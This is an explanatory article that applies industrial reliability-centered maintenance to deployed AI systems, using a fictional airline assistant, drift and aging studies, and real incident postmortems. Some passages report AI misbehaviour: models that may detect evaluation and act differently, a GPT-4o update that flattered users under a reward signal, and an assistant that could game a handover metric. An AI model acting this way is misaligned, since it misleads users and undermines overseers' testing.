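# Maintaining deployed AI models with the methods of industrial maintenance

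## What does reliability-centered maintenance mean when the equipment is an AI model?

Maintaining a deployed AI system means keeping it fit for its job after people have come to depend on it. A developer tests the model, the trained program at the centre of the system, before releasing it. An airline, a bank or a hospital then uses the model for months or years. During that time, customers ask new kinds of questions, staff rewrite the model's instructions, engineers replace parts of the software around it, and the facts it reports go out of date.

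Rao, Keller and colleagues studied this gap for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with federal agencies and outside experts. They found that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of real use. A model can also give different outputs to the same input, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in service. Practitioners agreed that someone should monitor these systems after release, but many lacked the basics for doing it. One asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, and another asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline.

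Industrial engineers faced a similar problem decades ago with aircraft, pumps and turbines. One of their most systematic answers is reliability-centered maintenance (RCM), which chooses maintenance tasks based on what a system must do, how it can fail and the consequences of each failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that the established methods of reliability engineering carry over to AI if engineers reinterpret some of the terms. A repair may mean retraining a model or narrowing its permissions. Exposure, which for a car means miles driven, may mean hours of work or calls to outside software. This is a perspective paper with three worked cases: road tests of self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of how perception errors spread. None involves a chatbot or an agent in daily use, so the paper supports the transfer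 as a reasonable proposal that is not yet proven in practice.

Pan and colleagues also distinguish the reliability of AI from AI for reliability. In AI for reliability, factories use machine learning to predict when a bearing will fail or to pull facts out of old repair records. In the reliability of AI, the AI system is the equipment that can fail. One of their examples involves both. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Nothing appears to have broken, but the technician has done the wrong thing to the machine. The assistant needs its own maintenance programme, in addition to the one the machine already has.

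### From overhaul by the calendar to seven questions

In the 1960s, US airlines checked their own experience and found that most failures had no connection with age, according to a maintenance guide by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Airlines had been overhauling engines and other components at fixed ages. The reasoning, as described in the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an online reference for building engineers, was that mechanical parts wear out, so they become less reliable with age and more frequent overhauls give more protection. The only difficulty was thought to be finding the right age limit.

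Nowlan and Heap (1978) set out the alternative in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)*. Both men worked for United Airlines, and the US Department of Defense sponsored their report because it wanted a guide for military equipment. They concluded that a policy based only on a maximum age would have little or no effect on the failure rate, whatever the limit. They reduced scheduled maintenance to four tasks: inspecting an item for a developing failure, reworking it before a set age, discarding it before a set age, and inspecting it for a failure that has already happened without the crew noticing. RCM consists of deciding which of these tasks, if any, each item needs. Some items need none. PNNL's example is a restroom ventilation fan, which can just run until it fails.

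The method spread to other industries in the 1980s, and the name spread faster than the method. Efficient Plant's *Is Streamlined RCM Worth the Risk?* (2001), an article by the maintenance consultant John Moubray, tells how the US Navy asked suppliers to use RCM in building a new class of ship. One company offered a procedure closely related to one from 1970, and defended it on the ground that it used a decision diagram and so did RCM. The Navy had no reply, because a change of policy in 1994 had voided the military standards that defined the term. The Society of Automotive Engineers filled the gap in 1999 with a standard called JA1011, whose current version is SAE International's *Evaluation Criteria for Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) Processes* (2024). It leaves the choice of procedure open but requires any procedure that bears the name to answer seven questions, in order. In plain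 words they are:

1. What must the equipment do for its users, where it now works, and how well must it do it?
2. In what ways can it fall short of that?
3. What events could cause each shortfall?
4. What happens when each of those events occurs?
5. In what way does each failure matter?
6. What can people do in advance to predict or prevent it?
7. What should they do if no such task exists?

The order matters. A popular shortcut starts from the maintenance tasks that a plant already carries out and asks which failure each one prevents. Moubray objects that this method can only find failures that somebody has thought of before. An AI team can miss failures in the same way if it starts from the charts it already has, typically response time, cost and server load, and works backwards to what they protect, because none of those charts would show a false answer.

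Engineers disagree about how much of this work is necessary. Moubray, who made his living from the full analysis, rejects nearly every shortened version. WBDG accepts a shorter analysis when people understand the equipment well and its failure could not kill anyone or ruin the business. It keeps the full analysis for catastrophic risks and for equipment that is new to the organisation. The dispute matters less for AI because few organisations have had a language-model assistant long enough to know how it fails, so by WBDG's criteria most of them should do the full analysis first.

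### A pump and an airline's assistant

Engineers often teach the vocabulary of RCM using a pump. A comparable AI example is a customer-service assistant on a hypothetical airline's website. The airline rents the underlying model from a developer. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, of which 2,000 concern refunds. When a customer asks about a refund, software searches the airline's policy documents and passes the relevant passages to the model, which writes a reply. A second program, the harm filter, reads each reply before the customer sees it and blocks anything abusive or dangerous. If the customer asks for a person, or the documents don't answer the question, the assistant hands the conversation over to staff.

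This airline and its figures are fictional, but Pan and colleagues cite a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

A *function* is what the equipment must do for its users, to a stated standard. According to WBDG, "to move water" is not an adequate function for a pump because it leaves out the flow rate and the pressure. The engineering handout *Failure Modes and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* gives a usable one, which is to transfer water from tank X to tank Y at no less than 800 litres a minute. "To answer refund questions" is also inadequate because it sets no standard. The airline could instead require that at least 98 in 100 refund answers agree with the policy in force on that day, and that each arrives within ten seconds. The standard expresses what the users need, which may be well below what the equipment can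 do. The pump in the handout, for example, can deliver 1,000 litres a minute. A model's score on a public benchmark is like that 1,000-litre figure because it measures capability, not what the airline's customers require.

A system has a *functional failure* when it cannot do what users require to the stated standard, even if it still runs. A pump that delivers 700 litres a minute has failed even though its motor turns, but one that has declined from 1,000 litres to 850 has not. Likewise, the assistant has failed if only 95 in 100 of its refund answers are right, even if they are prompt and well written. With 2,000 refund questions a day, that means 100 wrong answers, when the standard of 98 in 100 allows 40.

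A *failure mode* is a specific event or condition that causes a functional failure. A seized bearing or a burnt-out motor stops the water, while a worn impeller (the rotor that drives the water) or a partly blocked suction line reduces the flow. If the password that the airline's software uses to connect to the developer's servers expired, the assistant would stop replying. If its document search still returned last year's policy, it would keep replying, but some of its replies would be false.

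The handout sorts failure modes into three groups, which fit AI surprisingly well. In the first, capability falls below what users need, as when the impeller wears or the document collection loses files. In the second, the need rises above capability, as when somebody opens a valve downstream and draws 1,050 litres from a pump that can give 1,000, or the airline opens routes to a country whose refund law its documents do not cover. In the third, the equipment could never do the job. If the rented model has always miscalculated refunds on tickets with several flights, maintenance will not give it that ability. WBDG describes the same limit for machines, where maintenance can at best preserve the reliability that the design provided.

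*Condition monitoring* means checking a system in use for signs that a failure has begun. Technicians measure a pump's vibration, examine its oil for metal particles and check its temperature with an infrared camera. The airline could track the share of refund conversations that go to staff, or how often staff correct what the assistant told a customer, since either number might rise before complaints do.

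A *hidden failure* is one that nobody notices during normal operation. Moubray explains it with three identical pumps. Pump A works alone, so its owners try hard to anticipate its failure. Pump B has a standby, pump C, so its owners may reasonably let B run until it breaks. But if C fails while B is working, for instance because a mechanic has borrowed a part from it, the operators will probably not find out until B fails too. It therefore makes sense to start C from time to time to check that it runs, which is called a *failure-finding test*.

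The airline's harm filter is like pump C. If a software update disconnected it, the day's conversations would look the same as before, because the model rarely writes anything that needs blocking. To find the fault, someone has to send the filter a text that it should block. Moubray thought that industry badly neglected such protective devices. By his account, many maintenance programmes attend to fewer than a third of them, staff know about another third but ignore them, and often nobody knows that the rest exist. This is one consultant's impression of the plants he visited, not a survey, but it is a reason to list an AI system's safeguards before discussing anything more sophisticated.

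Moubray used the pumps mainly to show that identical equipment can need three different maintenance policies, depending on where it works. One developer may rent the same model to the airline, to a firm that drafts advertisements and to a clinic that summarises patients' notes. A wrong date is a nuisance in an advertisement but may be serious in the clinic. Each customer has to answer the seven questions for itself, and the developer's tests cannot replace that work.

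### The parts that change, and the world that changes around them

In everyday speech, "the model" often means the whole product. A deployed AI system consists of a model and its instructions, software, data sources, safeguards and servers, which can change separately.

| Part | What it is | A change that could harm the airline's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds | The developer replaces the rented model with a newer version |
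| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | Someone adds a request for shorter replies, and the model starts to omit exceptions to the refund rules |
| Surrounding software | Code that carries text between the customer, the search, the model and the booking records | An update renames a field, and the ticket type no longer reaches the model |
| Retrieved documents | Texts that the search supplies to the model | Last year's policy remains in the collection next to the new one |
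| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters and human review | An engineer makes the filter less strict to cut false alarms |
| Serving hardware | The computers that run the model | Overloaded servers push replies past ten seconds |

Pan and colleagues write that an updated document collection, an ambiguous prompt, an overbroad permission or a change in the format that an outside tool expects can undermine even a capable model. They conclude that a test result applies only to the exact configuration tested. Under this rule, engineers must record any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts.

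*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate a computer much as a person does, reaches a similar view from a security perspective. It divides maintenance into care of the model, of its environment (redesigned screens, new permission prompts, altered tools) and of the wider ecosystem of plug-ins and added skills. It treats maintenance as what determines whether earlier assurance still holds after a change. If the surroundings change faster than the checks on them, a deployment can reopen old risks even if its basic design stays the same.

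The rule is sound but hard to apply, because it is difficult to tell what a change has affected. A mechanic who replaces a pump's seal has a fair idea which other parts to check, but one new sentence in a system prompt can influence every reply the assistant writes. If each small edit required a complete retest, the airline would either stop editing or stop testing, so it needs a way to match the size of the test to the risk of the change.

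Even with all six parts frozen, the system can start to fail because the world changes. This is called *drift*, and it has two forms. In the definitions below, *x* is a customer's question, including the circumstances, and *y* is the correct answer. *Input drift* is a change in *P(x)*, how often each kind of question arrives. *Concept drift* is a change in *P(y | x)*, the correct answer to a given question.

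A strike illustrates input drift. Suppose the assistant gets 99% of ordinary refund questions right but only 90% of those about strikes, where the rules are complicated. In a normal week, 5% of questions are about strikes, and overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 98.55%, which meets the airline's standard with about 29 wrong answers a day. In a week when cabin crews strike, that share rises to 40%. The assistant is as accurate as before on each kind of question, but overall accuracy falls to 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 95.4%, and about 92 customers a day get a wrong answer.

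As an example of concept drift, suppose the airline extends free cancellation from 24 hours to 48. A customer who wants to cancel 30 hours after booking asks the same question as last month's customers, but the right answer has changed from no to yes. Customers notice nothing if someone updates the policy documents that day and the model follows them. But if the old document stays in place, the assistant keeps refusing refunds that people are owed.

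The airline's old tests would not catch this, because an assistant that still said no to the 30-hour customer would get full marks on last month's test. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, reports that drift can quickly make test cases obsolete, and that a system which keeps learning can outgrow its test oracles, the answer keys testers use to mark its output. Concept drift is the harder of the two to find. An operator can see a surge of strike questions from the questions alone, but a change in the right answers shows up only when someone who knows the new ones checks the replies. Rao and colleagues found that such checked answers are often late, expensive or missing once a system is in use.

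Pan and colleagues list drift as a failure mode, which in RCM means a possible cause of a failure rather than the failure itself. If the share of strike questions rose from 5% to 8%, accuracy would slip to about 98.3%, and the airline would have drift but no functional failure.

### The first two questions, answered for the airline

An RCM analysis begins with a worksheet of functions and the ways in which each can fall short. For the assistant it could look like this:

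| Function and standard | Complete failure | Partial failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer refund questions according to the policy in force that day: at least 98 in 100 correct, each within ten seconds | Customers receive no answers | Fewer than 98 in 100 are correct, or replies take longer than ten seconds |
| Block harmful replies: at least 99 in 100, while blocking no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless ones | The filter lets everything through | The filter misses more than 1 harmful reply in 100, or blocks too many harmless ones |
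| Hand over to staff within two minutes when the customer asks for a person or the documents do not settle the question, while passing on no more than 15 in 100 refund conversations | No conversation reaches staff | Some requests go unanswered, customers wait too long, or staff receive more conversations than they can handle |

The airline chooses these numbers and has to defend them. Forty wrong answers a day may be tolerable if they misstate how long a refund takes to arrive, but intolerable if they deny people refunds. The airline might therefore split the first function and set a stricter standard for answers that refuse a refund.

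The assistant also has no equivalent of a flow meter. Someone has to compare its answers with the policy, and two employees may read an awkward clause differently. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. By that standard, an assistant that gave the right refund from memory, without consulting the current document, would have failed, because it would give the same answer after the policy changed. They also count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but it makes the limit of 15 in 100 on handovers necessary, because an assistant could otherwise easily reach 98 in 100 by handing over all but the easiest questions.

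The failures in these rows also differ in how soon the airline would notice them. It would hear within minutes if customers received no answers at all, but a filter that let everything through could go unnoticed for months.

The functions also depend on one another. If the document search fails, the assistant should pass every refund question to staff, as its third function requires. Staff would then receive 2,000 refund conversations a day, against a limit of 300, and customers would be stuck in a queue. The worksheet shows the loss of refund answers and, soon afterwards, of the human help meant to replace them, whereas a list of components would show only a search fault.

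## Do AI models wear out?

Replacing equipment on a schedule makes sense only if the equipment becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Engineers check this with the *conditional probability of failure*, the probability that an item still working at age *t* will fail by age *t + Δ*. If *T* is the age at which the item fails, this probability is *P(T ≤ t + Δ | T > t)*.

Suppose an airport installs 1,000 identical pumps, and 10% of those still working fail each year. In the first year, 100 pumps fail. About 656 reach the fifth year, and 66 of them fail during it, a third fewer than in the first year. But a surviving pump is still exactly as likely to fail as a new one, so replacing it would not reduce failures. According to WBDG, this likelihood describes the effect of age on a whole population and does not track the condition of any single item.

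### Six curves, and only three that rise with age

Nowlan and Heap plotted this probability against age for equipment at United Airlines and found six shapes. Two later studies, one Swedish and one by the US Navy, found the same shapes in different proportions. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) sets the three side by side:

| Curve | Conditional probability of failure as the item ages | United, 1968 | Sweden, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
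|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("bathtub") | High at first, then low and steady, then rising steeply | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| B | Steady or rising slowly, then rising steeply | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| C | Rising slowly, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| D | Low when new, rising quickly to a steady level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| E | The same at every age | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| F | High at first, then steady or rising very slowly | 68% | 66% | 29% |

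Curves A to C add up to 11%, 8% and 23% in the three studies. From this, NASA reports that 8 to 23% of failures were age-related and 77 to 92% were random. But the figures are percentages of equipment types, not of failures, so a type of valve that fails every month counts the same as one that fails once a decade.

"Random" is also an imprecise label. Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette, two maintenance consultants writing for Reliabilityweb, object that the risk in curve F depends on age too, because it is high early in life. Curves D, E and F all lack a wear-out age at which to schedule a replacement.

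A tyre or a brake pad often has a typical age at which it fails, because one process wears it down. A complex machine contains hundreds of parts that fail for different reasons at different times, so its failures don't cluster around a single age. Some causes, such as lightning or a careless mechanic, have nothing to do with age. Even simple parts can be unpredictable. When testers ran thirty identical ball bearings until they failed, the lifetimes varied so much that NASA rules out any effective maintenance schedule based on time.

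The Navy's figures differ from the others, with 20% of items on the two curves that end in a steep rise. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* attributes this partly to the corrosive sea environment. It also suggests that few items failed early because the Navy tests and runs in its equipment before putting it into service. A valve kept in a dry warehouse for the same number of years would have corroded less, so part of what the Navy recorded as the effect of age was due to salt water. People likewise mistake the effects of an AI model's environment for the effects of age.

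### Small prediction models that got worse with time

AI models do not wear out with use as brake pads do. A model's weights are numbers in a file, and apart from an occasional memory fault, the file stays the same through years of service. But the model's accuracy can still fall as the time since its training grows.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, presented the first analysis of this effect, which they called "AI aging". They defined a model's age as the time since it was last trained. They assembled 32 datasets with several years of dated records, covering the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 shares. They trained four standard types of prediction model on each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest and a boosted ensemble (which both combine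 many decision trees), and a neural network.

They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one they picked a random date *t₀*, trained a model on the year of data before it and tested that model on data from *dT* days later. This gave them a fleet of models of different ages, which an organisation with one deployed model does not have. They measured the relative error:

*E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)*

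*MSE* is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A relative error of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and 2 means its MSE has doubled.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model type and dataset. They do not state how large a rise in error counted as degradation, so the figure may include models that became slightly worse as well as models that became useless. The pairs are also not independent tests, because all four model types learned from the same records and a single winter storm can delay flights at several of the airports in the data.

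How the models got worse is more informative than the total. In some pairs, the error rose gradually, no faster than in proportion to the model's age. In others, it stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to degrade, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Some models kept a reasonable median error, but the gap between their better and worse results widened. For example, a model that predicts flight delays might still be off by ten minutes on a typical day but be off by two hours increasingly often.

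Gradual change in the data can cause a model to fail abruptly. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast a share price above the highest one in that data. It may work well until the share price rises above that maximum, after which its forecasts are all too low. A linear regression can extend the trend, so it may not fail.

### Is "aging" the right word?

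Vela and colleagues argue that aging is separate from drift. They excluded data in which the quantity being predicted changed abruptly, and most models still got worse. Some models stayed accurate for years although their data visibly drifted. They conclude that the causes of aging lie in the models rather than the data.

Their experiments establish the narrower conclusion that models differ greatly in how much change in the data they tolerate, as steel and plastic pipes differ in how well they withstand salt water. A trained model is a fixed function *f*, and its expected squared error at time *t* is the average of *(y − f(x))²* over the cases that occur at that time. If the distribution of those cases, *P(x, y)*, stays the same, so does the average. A lasting rise in error therefore requires some change in the data, though the change may be too gradual to notice, or may be in the relation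 between *x* and *y*, where a chart of *y* would not show it.

The seasonal results also suggest that models don't wear out as machine parts do. In one airport dataset and one clinic dataset, the error rose and fell in a yearly cycle, so an older model could be more accurate than a younger one, whereas a worn bearing doesn't recover on its own. On the weather data, the error of a neural network trained on only three months had a stronger cycle and higher peaks than that of one trained on a full year. Unfamiliar seasons explain this difference better than the passage of time does.

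Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, include the training data in their definition of an AI system's operating environment. By that definition, an object that never appeared in training is outside the conditions the system was built for, even on the system's first day of use. Use does not wear a model down, but each new call may involve an input unlike those in its training data.

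These models were also small, and each predicted one number. A language model answers questions on thousands of subjects, and some of its facts can go out of date while others stay correct.

### How a language model goes out of date

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, as a series of answers, each correct between two dates. A model's knowledge stops at its *training cutoff*, the latest date its training data cover, so its answer about the chief executive becomes wrong when someone else takes the job.

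A collection of such facts goes out of date gradually. Suppose the airline's assistant answered refund questions from memory, without document search, and 99% of its answers were right at the training cutoff. If one rule in twenty changed each year and customers asked about all rules equally often, the share of right answers after *t* years would be about 0.99 × 0.95^*t*. It would fall below the airline's standard of 98% after about ten weeks and reach 89% after two years.

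No rule in this example becomes more likely to change as it gets older, so each one follows the flat curve E. Accuracy falls because nobody replaces the expired facts, just as a building gets darker if nobody replaces the dead bulbs, even though the remaining bulbs are as good as ever. This largely explains how a model can get worse with time when nothing in it decays.

Law is a good area for testing whether models wear out, because statutes change on known dates. Until the end of 2024, for example, a German tenant needed a signed, written statement to object to the termination of a lease. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on 312 questions whose answers depend on which version of the law applies. When models had to answer from memory about amendments made after their training cutoff, their accuracy fell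 severely.

A model can also mistake something new for something false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether language models can tell genuine references from invented ones. On papers from 2024 and 2025, four models that had previously done well, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged genuine references 35 to 62 percentage points more often. The increase itself is more certain than its size, because rewording the instructions alone changed the rate of false alarms by 10 to 37 points.

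### A slope where one would expect a cliff

*LLMLagBench* (2025) found that one model can have several partial knowledge cutoffs, because different phases of training add different knowledge. The developer's declared cutoff can also differ from the measured one by months or even years. The airline therefore cannot reliably tell its model's age from the declared cutoff.

Models are often less accurate about recent facts, even those from before their training cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, a superseded one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know". GPT-5 picked the current recommendation about 71% of the time and the superseded one about 15% of the time. Across the models, accuracy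 fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) found a similar decline in programming. It tested models on 29 versions of software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Scores fell with newer releases for commands that had changed between versions, but stayed flat for commands that hadn't. The decline appeared even in models whose training cutoff came after every release in the test, such as GPT-5.5. If closeness to the cutoff were the cause, both sets of scores should have fallen.

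Both papers suggest that the cause is the amount of text available at the time of training. Other writers have had years to cite and repeat a guideline from 2012, but few have mentioned one from last spring. Part of what looks like aging is therefore present on the day of release. However, both studies tested models at only one point in time, using material from different dates, so they show which periods the models know less about but not how fast a given model declines.

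*Test of Time* (2025) is the main evidence against the idea that models wear out. It tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had written from research papers covering 26 months, and found no decline after the models' training cutoffs. It also reworded programming problems on which earlier work had reported a decline. The solutions stayed the same, but the decline disappeared. Rewording had the same effect on questions based on Wikipedia. A falling score may therefore mean only that a model had seen the wording of the older test questions.

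This is a good reason to distrust slopes from public benchmarks, but it is a weaker objection to the German results, where the correct answer had changed. Even a capable model, which may be able to solve a new programming problem, cannot deduce that parliament has replaced a signature with an email.

All these tests use fixed sets of questions, so they do not measure what happens when customers start asking different ones. The effect of the airline's strike week follows from arithmetic, but these studies do not show how large such effects are in real services.

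### Does document search solve the problem?

Giving a model current documents to read, known as *retrieval*, can work well as a remedy for outdated knowledge. Prior and colleagues built two systems that worked out the date of the events in a question and then searched only the versions of the law in force on that date. Both improved answers substantially on every type of question. Ordinary web search improved answers inconsistently and led models to apply new law to old events.

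One of their questions concerns a German police officer who ordered a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge who was available. The order was unlawful, but it would have been lawful under a rule that took effect that August. Similarly, a customer who booked before the airline extended free cancellation to 48 hours may still be under the 24-hour rule, in which case a search that always returned the newest policy would give the wrong answer.

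In medicine the gains were smaller and less certain. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two sets of search tools. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines fell by 3.15 percentage points with one set and rose by 5.6 with the other, and the changes for GPT-4.1 were between these. In one failure they examined, the system had retrieved the right guideline along with other web pages that conflicted with it, and they attribute the wrong answer to that conflict.

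Retrieval therefore offsets the loss when it supplies the applicable version of a document and excludes the others. It also creates maintenance work, because a newly trained model can repeat a superseded document as readily as an older model can.

### Which failures depend on age?

The password that connects the airline's software to the developer's servers has the clearest age limit of any part of the system. If it expires after a year, replacing it in the eleventh month will prevent a failure. Few other parts are so predictable. Knowledge held in the weights also goes out of date, but only as fast as the facts change. An assistant that taught Latin grammar could keep the same weights for decades, while one that quoted fares from memory might be wrong within hours.

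Other failures happen when conditions change. If cabin crews strike or the airline opens a route to a country with different refund laws, a model trained last month may do as badly as one trained two years ago. Time matters only because it brings more chances for such events. Replacing the model at a fixed age would not help unless the new one had been trained on the changed conditions, so the airline has to watch what customers ask.

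Some failures depend on neither. A model that has always miscalculated refunds on tickets with several flights was defective from the start, and the defect should be caught in testing before release. An update that renames a field can break a system of any age, and in that case the maintenance itself causes the failure.

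## Can maintenance itself make a model worse?

An overhaul can break a machine that was working. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a guide to Nowlan and Heap's findings, explains that taking a complex item apart and reassembling it brings back the risks it had when new. A mechanic may pinch a seal or fit a defective new part.

Suppose a pump has a 5% chance of failing in its first month after assembly and a 1% chance in each later month. After the first month, it has an 11% chance of failing within the next year if its owners leave it alone. Overhauling it at the start of that year raises the chance to 15%, and overhauling it every three months raises it to 25%. Efficient Plant's *When increasing the PM period improves reliability* (2010) describes a breaker that failed more often after its owners shortened the interval between services.

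Updating an AI system carries a similar risk, because the new configuration has no record of working in service. The comparison is loose, since mechanics overhaul a pump to restore its original condition, whereas developers usually update a model to change what it does. An airline can't refuse every update, because some correct its refund rules or close a security hole. A faulty update can also do wider damage than a botched overhaul of one pump, because it can reach millions of people in a day. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of seven faults caused by their own changes.

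### A reward for pleasing the user

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

The fault began in training. OpenAI refines a model by having it write replies, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several reward signals *r*, each of which counts for a set share *s*:

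*R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ*

The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could reward flattery without anyone intending it. For example, if a user describes a poor business plan, an honest reply might score 0.8 on the original signal but only 0.5 on user ratings, because users dislike criticism. A flattering reply might score 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

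These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real shares. The update also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The combined model also did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these reports against the good test results, released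 the model, and later called that the wrong decision.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use and user feedback could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The flawed version was in service for about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the same week, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

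### Three faults in the servers

In August 2025 some of Anthropic's Claude models got worse even though nobody had retrained them. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's account, traces the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming option to let the model take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which misdirected far more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

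The error affected users unevenly, which those averages don't show. The routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose there were 1,000 conversations of 50 messages each. If every message had its own 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 330 conversations would contain at least one misrouted message, and most of those would contain only one. If the first message settled the route for the whole conversation, only eight conversations would be affected, but every message in them would go to the wrong server. The overall share is 0.8% either way. The real pattern lay somewhere between these extremes, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had extended the fix to all platforms by 18 September.

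A separate mistake in a server setting, made on 25 August, corrupted some of the text. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the reply, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in how the server selected tokens. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server picks at random from the most likely ones. Sorting all the tokens takes time because Anthropic splits each model across many chips, so its engineers used a shortcut that might miss a few improbable tokens. In certain configurations, the shortcut dropped the most probable token instead. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the root cause, and removed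 the workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had also been masking the defect in the shortcut.

This defect was hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They restored the older code for the small model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Later they replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a minor loss of efficiency.

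Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. The company's tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still answer test questions correctly. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

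### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic introduced another three faults, this time in Claude Code itself, the tool that lets a Claude model read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes the faults.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it replies, from high to medium. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 had sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the product, and most of them kept the new default. But many complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high setting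 on 7 April.

This was a deliberate trade of quality for speed, not a bug. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the model here, but a programmer who cares about the quality of the finished code would hardly notice the distinction. In RCM terms, Anthropic changed the standard of performance without first finding out what standard its users required.

A real bug followed on 26 March. Claude Code keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation so that, at later turns, the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. To reduce the cost of resuming old sessions, engineers decided to delete the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but the code deleted it at every turn from then on. If a programmer took more than an hour for lunch and then worked through another 20 turns, the model had only the most recent block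 of reasoning instead of the reasoning from all 20. Programmers saw it repeat itself, forget things and make odd tool choices.

The bug also raised the cost the change was meant to reduce. Anthropic's servers store the text of recent conversations so they don't have to process it again, and each deletion made the stored copy useless. The company thinks this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

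The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, many kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused harm only in sessions that had been left idle, which few tests imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal systems, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

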